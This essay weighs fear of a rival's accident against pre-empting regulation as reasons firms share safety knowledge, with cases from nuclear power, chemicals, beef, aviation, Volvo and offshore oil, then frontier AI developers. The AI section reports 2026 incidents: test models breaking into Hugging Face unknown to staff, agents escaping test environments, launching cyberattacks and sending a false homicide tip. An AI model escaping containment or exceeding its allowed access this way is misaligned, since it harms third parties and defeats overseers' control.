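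Trading knowledge, as the steel minimill engineers do, can also encourage discovery, because a firm must learn something itself before it has anything to trade. But it excludes the firm furthest behind on safety, where the others have the most reason to fear an accident.

### Telling the motives apart

Arden may gain from sharing even if the shared knowledge prevents no accidents, because legislators who see it sharing may drop a bill. If visible sharing lowers the chance of binding rules by v, Arden gains v × R. With R at $5 billion, lowering that chance by 0.3 percentage points is worth $15 million, as much as lowering Coster's chance of a disaster by a full percentage point. A firm that can reassure legislators cheaply may therefore prefer that to making its rivals safer.

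Firms that fear a rival's accident should behave differently from firms that hope to preempt regulation through appearances:

| | Fear of a rival's accident | Regulatory preemption through appearances |
|---|---|---|
| What they share | Whatever works, including lessons from their own accidents | Modest commitments that most firms can already meet |
| Who receives it | Above all the firm most likely to have a disaster | As many firms as possible |
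| Publicity | Little or none | As much as possible |
| Timing | When they discover a danger | When a bill or regulator threatens |
| Once the political threat has passed | They carry on | They lose interest |

The firms that fear an accident most should also be the largest and most specialised, since they lose most when customers abandon the industry. Lenox describes this pattern in Responsible Care. The leading members tended to be large firms concentrated in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, while firms that stayed out tended to be small or to do little chemical production. Either motive could explain this pattern, though, because a strict chemicals law would also have cost Dow and DuPont the most.

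A firm that quietly helps a weak rival may fear damage to the industry's reputation or the law that would follow an accident. A disaster would cause both losses, so either fear gives Arden the same reason to prevent it, and the help alone doesn't show which fear is behind it. Arden's behavior after the strict law has passed would reveal more. It should stop helping Coster if it was worried only about that law, but continue if it was worried about frightened customers.

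The available evidence probably also exaggerates the importance of appearances, because a firm that wants to impress legislators issues a press release, while an engineer who phones a competitor with a warning may leave no record.

Timing can also mislead, because accidents often cause political threats. A programme launched a few months after a disaster could be an attempt to prevent the next accident or to stop a bill. The most useful cases involve only one of the two, such as an election that brings in legislators who favour regulation when no accident has happened, or a near miss that engineers across the industry know about but politicians don't.

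## Which motives were at work when industries shared?

The two motives are hard to separate in most industries. American nuclear operators, chemical makers and beef packers each stepped up their joint safety work after a disaster that frightened both the public and legislators. Some explanations are still more likely than others, given what the firms shared, who could see it and whether binding rules came anyway.

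### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an industry committee recommended that the electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Executives from two utilities, Duke Power and Salt River Project, led the planning. A National Academies account written during the planning describes INPO as a long-term solution to the problems of running nuclear plants.

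INPO spends five to six weeks inspecting each plant every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. It rates the plants confidentially and circulates reports of mishaps so other operators can look for the same fault. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to this harsh but private review and to the involvement of top executives from every American nuclear station, rather than to federal authority, fines or public embarrassment.

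People in the nuclear industry said they feared one another's mistakes. Marvin Fertel, who ran a nuclear policy organisation in Washington, told reporters that INPO helped stop any operator from doing something that would "hurt the industry as a whole". The best-known name for this idea comes from the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The operators had good reason to worry. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

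The confidential ratings suggest that the utilities wanted to prevent accidents and not merely to look responsible, because legislators can't be impressed by ratings they never see. But fear of the government probably motivated the utilities too. A reactor can run only with official permission, which the government might have withdrawn from every utility after a second meltdown. The utilities would therefore have had the same reason to help a badly run plant whether they feared the public or the regulator more.

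If nuclear companies hoped to avoid new rules altogether, they failed. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes the new federal regulations of 1979 to 1985 and credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe.

Insurance is another possible explanation. The operators' legal duty to help pay for one another's accidents hadn't produced an effective safety body before Three Mile Island, so it was evidently not enough by itself. But after the accident the utilities were also working on insurance, and an insurer that charges badly run plants more gives their managers a reason to improve that is separate from the industry's reputation.

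Utilities also had unusually little to lose by sharing. Their local customers were captive, so helping one another lost them almost no sales. There were also few utilities involved. At the time of the oil spill report, 26 of them owned all 66 American reactor sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. INPO is therefore good evidence that fear of a peer's accident can sustain sharing for decades, but weak evidence that it can do so among competing firms.

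Most observers think safety improved after the Three Mile Island accident. Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling practices before the accident and INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. A plant that keeps breaking down can't run that much, but running time doesn't measure safety, and an operator could raise it for a while by postponing repairs. INPO and the regulator also covered all the same plants, so nobody can separate their effects by comparing plants that had only one of them.

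### Chemicals after Bhopal

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme of 1989 agreed to follow common codes for managing health, safety and pollution. The programme was more self-regulation than knowledge sharing, though Lenox mentions that firms could also learn from one another by joining. The industry's trade association openly cited both regulation and reputation as motives. It argued that voluntary action would cut pollution more cheaply than government regulation, and complained that outsiders blamed every chemical company for one company's failures.

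Congress still passed binding rules. In 1986 it required plants to tell the public about the hazardous chemicals they stored and released, and in 1990 it required many of them to plan for accidental releases. Responsible Care started too late to prevent the 1986 law and didn't prevent the 1990 one. It may have made later rules milder, but we can't know what Congress would have passed without it.

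King and Lenox (2000) found that dirtier firms were generally more likely to join the programme, though a few large, relatively clean companies also joined. Members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other firms, and there was weak evidence that they did so more slowly. The programme let firms monitor themselves for its first ten years, and it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

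Lenox suggests that many of the dirtier firms joined for legal protection. A company that follows its industry's standard practices can more easily convince a court that it wasn't negligent, even if it pollutes more than most. Legal protection would attract the firms most likely to be sued, even in an industry with no collective reputation to protect and no threat of new laws.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants whose owners had not joined, but that members had fewer accidents. Firms that joined because they feared another Bhopal might well behave this way, since an explosion is more likely to make the news than a slow leak into a river. But an explosion can also kill a firm's own workers and wreck its plant, so members had private reasons to prioritize preventing accidents.

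The programme eventually became stricter, a change King describes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. After some resistance to the study's findings, the industry replaced the programme's leaders, brought in outsiders to verify compliance and created a system for disciplining and helping firms that fell short. King believes the changes worked, though he is not a neutral judge because his own research helped bring them about. He cites a 2005 paper in which he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that participants had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste.

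King's account also partly explains how industries enforce self-regulation. Trade associations risk breaking antitrust law if they punish members, so in his view the effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. If he is right, the threat of a law can be useful even to firms that mainly care about reputation, because they can use it to press careless members of their association to improve.

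### Beef after the 1993 outbreak

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected people in the western United States with E. coli O157:H7, a bacterium little known at the time. Food Safety News' *Jack in the Box and the Decline of E. coli* (2013) reports that 623 people fell ill and four children died.

The government acted first. In September 1994 Michael Taylor, the head of federal meat inspection, announced that raw ground beef containing the bacterium was "adulterated", a legal term previously applied to things like harmful chemicals and foreign objects. The industry sued, but a court upheld the policy as a rational response to an emerging problem, as Food Safety News' *Policy Changes Since the Jack in the Box E. coli Outbreak* (2013) reports. In 1996 the government also required meat plants to control hazards in advance and test for microbes, according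 to the food scientists' association IFT.

Five years later, in 2001, the board of the trade body, the American Meat Institute, voted to treat food safety as non-competitive so that members would exchange strategies and technologies, according to O'Halloran's *American Meat Institute points out progress on RTE meat and poultry safety* (2013). The following summer, an outbreak led to the recall of 18.6 million pounds of ground beef from ConAgra. In January 2003, about 200 industry officials met in San Antonio to discuss how to eliminate E. coli O157:H7. CIDRAP News' *Beef industry groups promise steps to combat E coli O157:H7* lists standard safety testing at packing plants among the steps they agreed on. By November, the industry had published recommended methods for slaughter and grinding, according to CIDRAP News' *Beef industry lists best ways to combat E coli O157:H7* (2003).

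(The order of events is a little less tidy than this. Beef Research (2020), an industry history, dates the beef safety council that organised the meeting to 1997 and says its founders already wanted safety to be an industry goal instead of a competitive advantage. Food Quality & Safety's *Beef Industry Releases First Best Practice Guidelines* dates the council to 2003. Either way, the government had moved first.)

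James Reagan of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association explained that when beef makes people sick, it damages the whole industry's image. "We could no longer look at safety being an economic advantage," he said. He described staff from Tyson, Cargill and JBS, who would normally never talk to one another, exchanging data about what worked. Small producers received the same information, along with access to expert consultants, as we would expect if firms feared an accident at the weakest company.

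The sharing came seven years after the 1994 rule, too late to prevent it, but it could have been an attempt to prevent the next one. When the government banned six more strains of E. coli in 2011, the American Meat Institute objected that the ban would cost millions of dollars and might not make food safer, according to The National Provisioner's *AMI responds to FSIS “Big 6” E. coli ban* (2011). In a separate statement, the institute argued that science and technology worked better than "regulatory bans". Its opposition to new rules doesn't prove that the sharing was meant to avoid them.

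The 1994 rule may have encouraged sharing. Once contaminated ground beef was illegal, every packer needed a way to keep the bacterium out, and no packer could stand out just by doing so. Huffman (2006), the institute's head of scientific affairs, argued instead in *Control of E. coli O157:H7 in Beef Production* that the rule had held up progress for six to eight years because packers relied on testing the finished meat, which can't find every contaminated batch. In his view, progress came when the industry shared its methods and the regulator adjusted its policy. Huffman was speaking at a government meeting about salmonella in poultry, so he had a reason to play down what a ban could achieve.

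Large customers also forced changes. After the outbreak, Jack in the Box suspended its contracts with all its hamburger suppliers and wrote stricter ones that only two companies could meet. Costco later required its beef suppliers to treat carcasses with steam or an equally effective method. A supplier facing such demands will look for better methods whatever it thinks about the industry's reputation.

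Texas American Foodservice shared a technique that gave it a commercial advantage, the kind firms should be most reluctant to share. The technique was a system for sampling its hamburger patties every 15 minutes and testing them for bacteria. When the USDA Economic Research Service interviewed managers at Texas American and Jack in the Box in 2001 and 2002, both companies were actively explaining the system to others in the business, including competitors, because they believed that any outbreak put the entire industry's reputation at risk.

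Texas American seems to have lost little by sharing its system. Running it took constant discipline, and most buyers wouldn't pay enough for safer patties to make it worth copying. The company probably couldn't have kept the system secret anyway, because Jack in the Box and the DuPont unit that made the test were working with other suppliers. Texas American estimated that the system had brought in 25% to 30% of its new sales opportunities over three years. A firm can therefore reveal even a valuable technique at little risk if competitors will struggle to use it, but sharing it then does less to prevent their accidents.

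The industry also had an early warning that few outsiders noticed. In 1982 hamburgers from McDonald's infected at least 47 people in Oregon and Michigan with the same bacterium, but health agencies didn't name the chain. By 1988 Dave Theno, a food safety specialist whom Jack in the Box later hired, was working on the problem with a small group of worried beef producers. Most of the industry dismissed the outbreaks as one-offs, and in 1993 the chief executive of Jack in the Box still hadn't heard of the bacterium. So a known danger led a few firms to cooperate quietly before any public scare or threatened rule, but the rest joined only after a disaster.

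Contamination of ground beef rose from 1993 to 2001 and then fell by about 80% over the next decade or so, according to government estimates. Infections from all foods fell by about 40%, although they were rising for foods like spinach and lettuce. This timing fits Huffman's claim that sharing succeeded where the rule alone had failed. But steam treatment was also spreading, large buyers were testing more, and the regulator had told every beef processor to reassess its safety plan, so sharing may not explain the whole decline. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represented victims of the outbreak, credited both the industry and the 1994 rule.

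### Aviation and the protection of bad news

Airlines share records of their own mistakes, which most companies guard closely. They pool flight-recorder data and pilots' reports of errors so one airline can learn from a dangerous landing at another. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to punish honest mistakes that staff report, and it limits who may see the data.

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the oil spill commission says airlines care about one another's safety because the industry knows that it suffers as a whole if people distrust any one company. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and Boeing had a strong reason to persuade the rest because it wanted to sell airliners. This motive differs slightly from the fear that distrust of one company will spread to others, because Boeing was trying to win customers the industry had never had.

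The evidence on passengers is less clear. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes had little or no effect on demand, so airlines may overestimate how much one airline's crash frightens passengers away from the others. They could still share safety knowledge to protect demand, either because they fear a series of crashes or because they mistakenly believe that a single crash would drive passengers away.

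The wish to head off regulation is a poor explanation for why airlines pool safety information, because they already operate under detailed safety rules and the regulator itself takes part. A pilot who reports a near miss normally risks a penalty, and an airline that passes the report on risks having it used in court. The regulator's protection reduces these risks, which are a main deterrent to sharing, so even a weak motive may be enough to make airlines share.

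The commission reports 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s. By 1991 there were only four or five a year, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights, so the rate per flight had fallen by roughly 97% or more. American airlines began pooling flight-recorder data only after this period, so pooling can't have caused the improvement. Jet engines, radar, better training and the investigation of each crash are more likely causes.

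### Volvo's seat belt

Neither collective reputation nor the wish to head off regulation easily explains the best-known gift of safety technology. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which restrains the hips and upper body. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed it, and the company let other carmakers use the patent for free.

Sources disagree on when Volvo opened its seatbelt patent. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963, when all new Volvos came with the belt in the front seats. Portland Volvo, a dealer, says the company opened the patent immediately. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* says Volvo filed an "open patent" from the start, which gave it credit for the design but no royalties.

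The usual explanation for why Volvo shared its seat belt design is that the company thought it too important to keep to itself. Jalopnik's *Volvo Gave Away Their Most Important Invention To Save Lives* supports this with a remark that Alan Dessell, a Volvo managing director, made long after the decision. His account could be true, but Volvo has built its brand on safety and benefits from the story. The company still tells it in Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA*, which credits the shared invention with helping to save more than a million lives.

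Collective reputation is an unlikely motive for Volvo. When a driver without a proper belt died in another company's car, few people would have thought worse of Volvo. Heading off regulation is also an unlikely motive. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to persuade the American government and several others to make such belts compulsory. Volvo may have welcomed these rules because it already complied, but a company that wanted a law to burden its competitors would have little reason to give them a free way to obey it.

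Volvo may also have given up less than the story suggests. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new enough to patent, because another kind of three-point belt already existed. The older belt formed a Y across the body, while Bohlin's formed a V, which stayed in place better. Competitors might have challenged the patent or designed around it. Few carmakers were fitting belts in the late 1950s, so not many may have been willing to pay for the design. Patents are also published, so Volvo was giving competitors permission to use the design rather than revealing a secret.

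The most plausible explanation is that Volvo's managers cared about saving lives and also saw that sharing the belt would cost little and earn the company credit. No company document from the time establishes how much each motive mattered. The case shows that firms sometimes share safety technology even without a rival's accident or a threatened law to give them a reason.

### An industry that shared too little

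These cases are famous because firms shared, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose a hundred industries suffer a frightening accident and firms in all of them fear for their collective reputation, but only ten industries start sharing safety knowledge. A historian who studies only those ten will find the fear in every one and may conclude that it makes firms share, without seeing that firms in the other ninety had the same fear and didn't share.

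The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 had shown American oil companies that one firm's accident could hurt the whole industry's reputation, and some did share safety knowledge. Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of ExxonMobil, later told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that "safety is not proprietary" and that his company passed its best practices on to others in the industry. Yet 79 offshore wells in the Gulf of Mexico went out of control between 1996 and 2009, and in April 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded there, killing 11 people.

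The trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, had been more successful at resisting rules than at raising standards. From the early 2000s it fought a proposal to require every operator to adopt a full safety management system, and favoured voluntary practices instead. It also opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped identify risks. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning that almost every operator could already meet them. The government made the management systems compulsory only in September 2010, after the disaster.

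This is the clearest example among these industries of companies trying to head off regulation, and it involved weak standards and little useful sharing. The companies had the knowledge, since many of them already used such systems in the North Sea. Between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation.

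BP's record also shows that sharing safety knowledge may achieve little, because a firm that doesn't learn from its own accidents is unlikely to learn much from a competitor's. An independent panel found that BP had failed to apply the lessons of three accidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, and had repeated the same failings before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005.

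The commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO, even though it described the history of self-regulation as "highly checkered", according to Petroleum News. Oil & Gas Journal notes that creating one would be harder for the oil industry than it was for the utilities, because it is more fragmented, has more commercial secrets to protect and faces antitrust risks.

Even in the cases where firms shared, some bias remains in the evidence about their motives. Much of that evidence comes from trade bodies and company managers, often speaking many years later, and protecting an industry's good name is a more flattering motive than avoiding a law or reassuring an insurer.

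| Case | Fear of a rival's accident | Regulatory preemption | Other explanations | Did safety improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Strong: confidential reviews that continued for decades | Weak: new federal rules came anyway | Regulator, insurance, little competition between utilities | Probably, but the regulator's effect is hard to separate |
| Chemicals | Moderate: openly stated, and members had fewer accidents | Moderate: openly stated, but new laws came anyway | Protection from lawsuits | Fewer accidents, but no early gain on pollution |
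| Beef | Strong: competitors exchanged data and helped small producers | Weak for the 1994 rule, possible for later ones | Existing rules, large buyers, lawsuits | Yes, though several things changed at once |
| Aviation | Moderate: airlines depend on public trust, but crashes may not reduce demand | Weak: the regulator takes part | Protection from penalties and disclosure | Yes, but mostly before airlines pooled flight data |
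| Volvo's seat belt | Weak | Weak: Volvo's research encouraged regulation | Concern for lives, brand, a doubtful patent | Yes, once carmakers fitted the belt |
| Offshore oil before 2010 | Present, but too weak to raise common standards | Strong: the trade body resisted rules and set weak standards | Commercial secrets, antitrust, many operators | Not enough to match European waters |

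## Do frontier AI developers share one reputation?

Frontier AI developers seem to share one reputation among voters and officials more than among customers. In experiments, people readily hold one AI system's failure against others. In 2026, several developers had serious safety incidents within a few months, and governments soon scrutinized more than just the company that had the first one. There is much less evidence that customers turned away.

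### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm or another person doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong.

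The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it was almost the same in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later experiment, people who scored well on a quiz about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than people are. To test the idea, they told some participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. The gap between algorithm and person also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

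These experiments found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. But they didn't measure how much trust an algorithm loses when a different one fails, because every participant read about a failure of some kind.

One of the smaller experiments, with 299 participants, comes closest to the situation of AI developers. It compared failures by an algorithm, a person and a brand. People rated a second algorithm's chance of failing at 5.14, but a second brand's at only 4.21, no higher than a second person's. They mostly attributed the brand's failure to human decisions. So how people describe an AI accident may matter a lot. They may trust every developer less if they think an AI went out of control, but OpenAI's competitors may escape most of the blame if people think OpenAI was careless.

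*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) offers some support for this. Among 219 participants who judged a technician working with an AI system, the technician's failure lowered trust in the technician but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. However, a study of that size could easily fail to detect a modest effect.

### All AIs for the actions of one

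*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined a case closer to AI misbehaviour than a benefits calculator that gets its sums wrong. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, again from 1 to 7.

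The misconduct raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants, so people generalised about both groups. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, where higher is worse. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. The rating for Ezal the AI rose by 2.79 points, so the damage to AIs in general was about two-fifths as large.

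Even after reading about the misconduct, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. Their belief that AIs would do good things fell only slightly, from 4.95 to 4.73. Manoli and colleagues asked for ratings right after participants read an invented story, so the effect might fade within weeks. The story also didn't mention who had built the AI, so participants had no company to blame.

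Other experiments show people carrying their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, they adjusted their ratings only about half as much as the evidence justified.

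This is better evidence about one developer's products than about its rivals. If OpenAI's coding tool failed, people might doubt the company's travel advice. But Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and co-authors in which people who had used one bad algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

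In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the company said the models saw only public information. Anthropic also reported that its agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Anthropic's models also tried to get into government sites and that one sent a false tip about a homicide to law enforcement in Philadelphia. Meta and Google disclosed incidents too.

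Other companies' first public reaction to the Hugging Face attack was to worry about new rules. OpenAI's models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company. But many people feared what would happen once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, became as capable. Perrigo reports that open-weight models were thought to be three to six months behind.

Within days, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia also led dozens of companies into an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence.

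An accident with a closed model at one company led other companies to defend open models. They evidently thought politicians might impose a blanket penalty, like the fee Congress charged every chemical producer for toxic waste. Some may also have seen a chance to promote products they already wanted to sell. We can infer from the letter what the companies feared or hoped for, but not whether the public thought worse of them.

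### Did customers and investors punish everyone?

OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising after the attack, which would be surprising if customers had deserted the company or the whole industry. However, the latest figures come from unnamed sources.

The incidents may have cost developers sales even though revenue rose. Suppose a developer's sales grew by 40% in a year with an incident and would have grown by 50% without it. The company would have lost a lot of business, but outsiders would see only rapid growth. The same problem arose in the research on toy recalls, and it is worse in an industry growing this fast.

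There are still good reasons to expect a smaller reaction from AI customers than from toy buyers. Parents who heard about lead paint feared for their own children. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company during a test, which gave someone who drafts emails with a chatbot little reason to think the emails would get worse. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI could go to Anthropic, Google or Meta, but those companies had disclosed incidents too. The remaining choice was to do without a frontier model, which is expensive for a firm that has built its work around one.

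OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so its investors' reactions are hard to observe. Researchers could run an event study only on companies connected to it. The most dramatic day was 14 September. Kommersant's *Акции хайтек-компаний упали из-за опасений по поводу безопасности ИИ*, a Russian report that draws on the Financial Times, gives these falls:

| Company | Connection to AI | Fall in share price |
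|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Owns about 13% of OpenAI | Nearly 11% |
| SK Hynix | Makes AI chips | 6.35% |
| Samsung | Makes AI chips | 4% |
| Z.AI | Chinese AI developer | 6.2% |
| MiniMax | Chinese AI developer | 5.5% |

Investors sold shares in two Chinese developers that had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face, but this may not have been a large spillover from the attack, because the shares fell two months after it. In the days before they fell, a former Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could kill people on a huge scale, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

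Investors may therefore have feared slower spending on AI more than public distrust. Slower development means fewer chip orders, which would explain why the chipmakers' shares fell. It is also unclear how much of each fall, if any, was due to AI. South Korea's main share index dropped 3.26% that day, so Samsung did only slightly worse than the market. That comparison is partly circular, though, because a few large technology companies dominate the index.

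Lenders seem to have been calmer. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SoftBank raised more than its $10 billion target, though the lenders may have agreed to lend before the sell-off.

SoftBank's shares had fallen about as sharply in April, before any of these incidents, because the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI missed its targets for sales and new users. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump On Report of Startup Missing Targets*, a group of shares linked to OpenAI had risen by about 75% since the end of 2024, while a similar group linked to Google's owner, Alphabet, had risen by more than 300%. Investors don't treat AI developers as interchangeable when they judge who will make money.

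Investors also distinguished between AI developers when a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, threatened existing ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds the largest losses at AI laboratories that competed directly with the new model and lacked other strong businesses. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop AI models, had no significant losses. The study warns that other important news came out on the same days and that its figures do not adjust for the wider market, and the same warning applies to 14 September.

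### Voters who are not customers

Americans disliked and distrusted much of the AI industry before the July attack. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters about eight large technology companies. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% either trusted none of the eight most to develop AI responsibly or weren't sure which to choose. Google came first with 10%. (Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in showing that companies need some.)

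The same survey helps explain how distrust could rise without hurting sales. About 60% of the voters used AI tools rarely or never. They have no subscription to cancel, but they can vote, complain to a legislator or oppose a data centre. Of all the voters surveyed, 58% wanted more federal regulation, although 83% did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* describes a CNBC survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, in which more than two-thirds did not trust any of seven named technology chiefs to expand the use of AI responsibly. The seven included Amodei and Altman, but also Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said its causes went back decades.

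If he is right, the 2026 incidents can explain only part of the distrust. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a Pew poll that found scepticism at a new high in August 2026, a month after the attack. That result is consistent with the attack having done harm, but also with the earlier trend continuing.

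The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The article adds that such investigations can lead to civil penalties, and that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

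It isn't clear that OpenAI's accident led the FTC to investigate AI developers. CBS News says the FTC opened the investigation in the summer, and Keith cites a New York Post report that it had been under way for months, so it could have begun before or after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack in July. The investigation also covers more than the incidents, since Engadget, citing Axios, says the subpoenas seek marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards.

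The FTC has also treated developers differently. It sent the first subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reportedly planned to send demands to other companies later. Eight state attorneys general sued only OpenAI, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws. Existing law generally requires officials to show what a particular company did wrong, so lawsuits and fines will tend to fall on companies that have had their own incidents.

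The most widely shared penalty would be a new law, which could bind every developer, whatever its record. IPS Journal argues that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter rules, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and notes that Germany shut all its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. In the AI industry, this penalty is still mostly a threat, because by the end of September the main collective response from the White House was a set of voluntary commitments, which burden the companies far less than a strict law would.

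### The case for separate reputations

Some of this evidence could support the opposite conclusion, that each developer has its own reputation. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they sell under famous names. With each major model they publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results, and they let some outside organisations evaluate their models. The home battery buyers in the earlier examples had no comparable information.

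Voters do have different opinions of different companies. In the co/efficient survey, they viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably by an average of 20 points, but Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's X and xAI unfavourably by 20 to 42 points. Before the July attack, the research firm Roy Morgan surveyed 17,310 people in Australia. According to ACS's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it*, OpenAI fell seven places to become the 19th least trusted company, and distrust of Google and Nvidia also rose, while Amazon became more trusted.

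These differences seem to have little to do with AI safety. The companies American voters liked were mostly known for shopping, phones, search or office software. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, yet voters viewed it unfavourably even before its incidents became public. Roy Morgan attributed Nvidia's decline to worries about ethics and anti-competitive behaviour, and people have long worried about privacy at Google. A company can have a distinct reputation for its products and still share the industry's reputation for safety.

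Business customers are probably better at telling developers apart, because they can run their own tests, read system cards and ask difficult questions before signing a contract. Before the incidents, Anthropic had gained ground on OpenAI among programmers and businesses, according to the report that sent SoftBank's shares down in April. This shows that customers will switch developers for a product they prefer, so a developer known for safety could in principle win business after a rival's accident.

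In July, Anthropic was the obvious candidate to set itself apart as safer, but its own incidents weakened that claim. A developer that says it is different also needs somebody credible to check the claim, as with certificates in other industries. In Longoni and colleagues' study, a few sentences were enough to remove the generalisation because participants had no reason to doubt them. People who already distrust AI companies may not believe the same sentences in an advertisement.

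The experiment on brands gives the best support for the view that developers have separate reputations, since people generalised less from brand to brand than from algorithm to algorithm. In *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, an opinion piece on a personal blog, Trent (2026) claims that headlines rarely stay focused on the company at fault and become stories about AI agents going rogue. Together, the experiment and Trent's claim suggest that companies have more to fear from a rival's accident if the public blames the technology than if it blames the rival's management.

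### Why the 2026 incidents are a poor test

To measure a spillover properly, we would need a developer that had no incident, so that we could see whether people trusted it less after OpenAI's. But in 2026 the best-known developers disclosed incidents within a few months of one another. If trust in Anthropic fell by the autumn, the cause might have been OpenAI's conduct or Anthropic's own.

Some generalisation would also be reasonable. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that all developers test their agents carefully and a 50% chance that they all test carelessly. A careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, and a careless one has a 60% chance. Before hearing any news, she puts each developer's chance of an incident that year at 35%.

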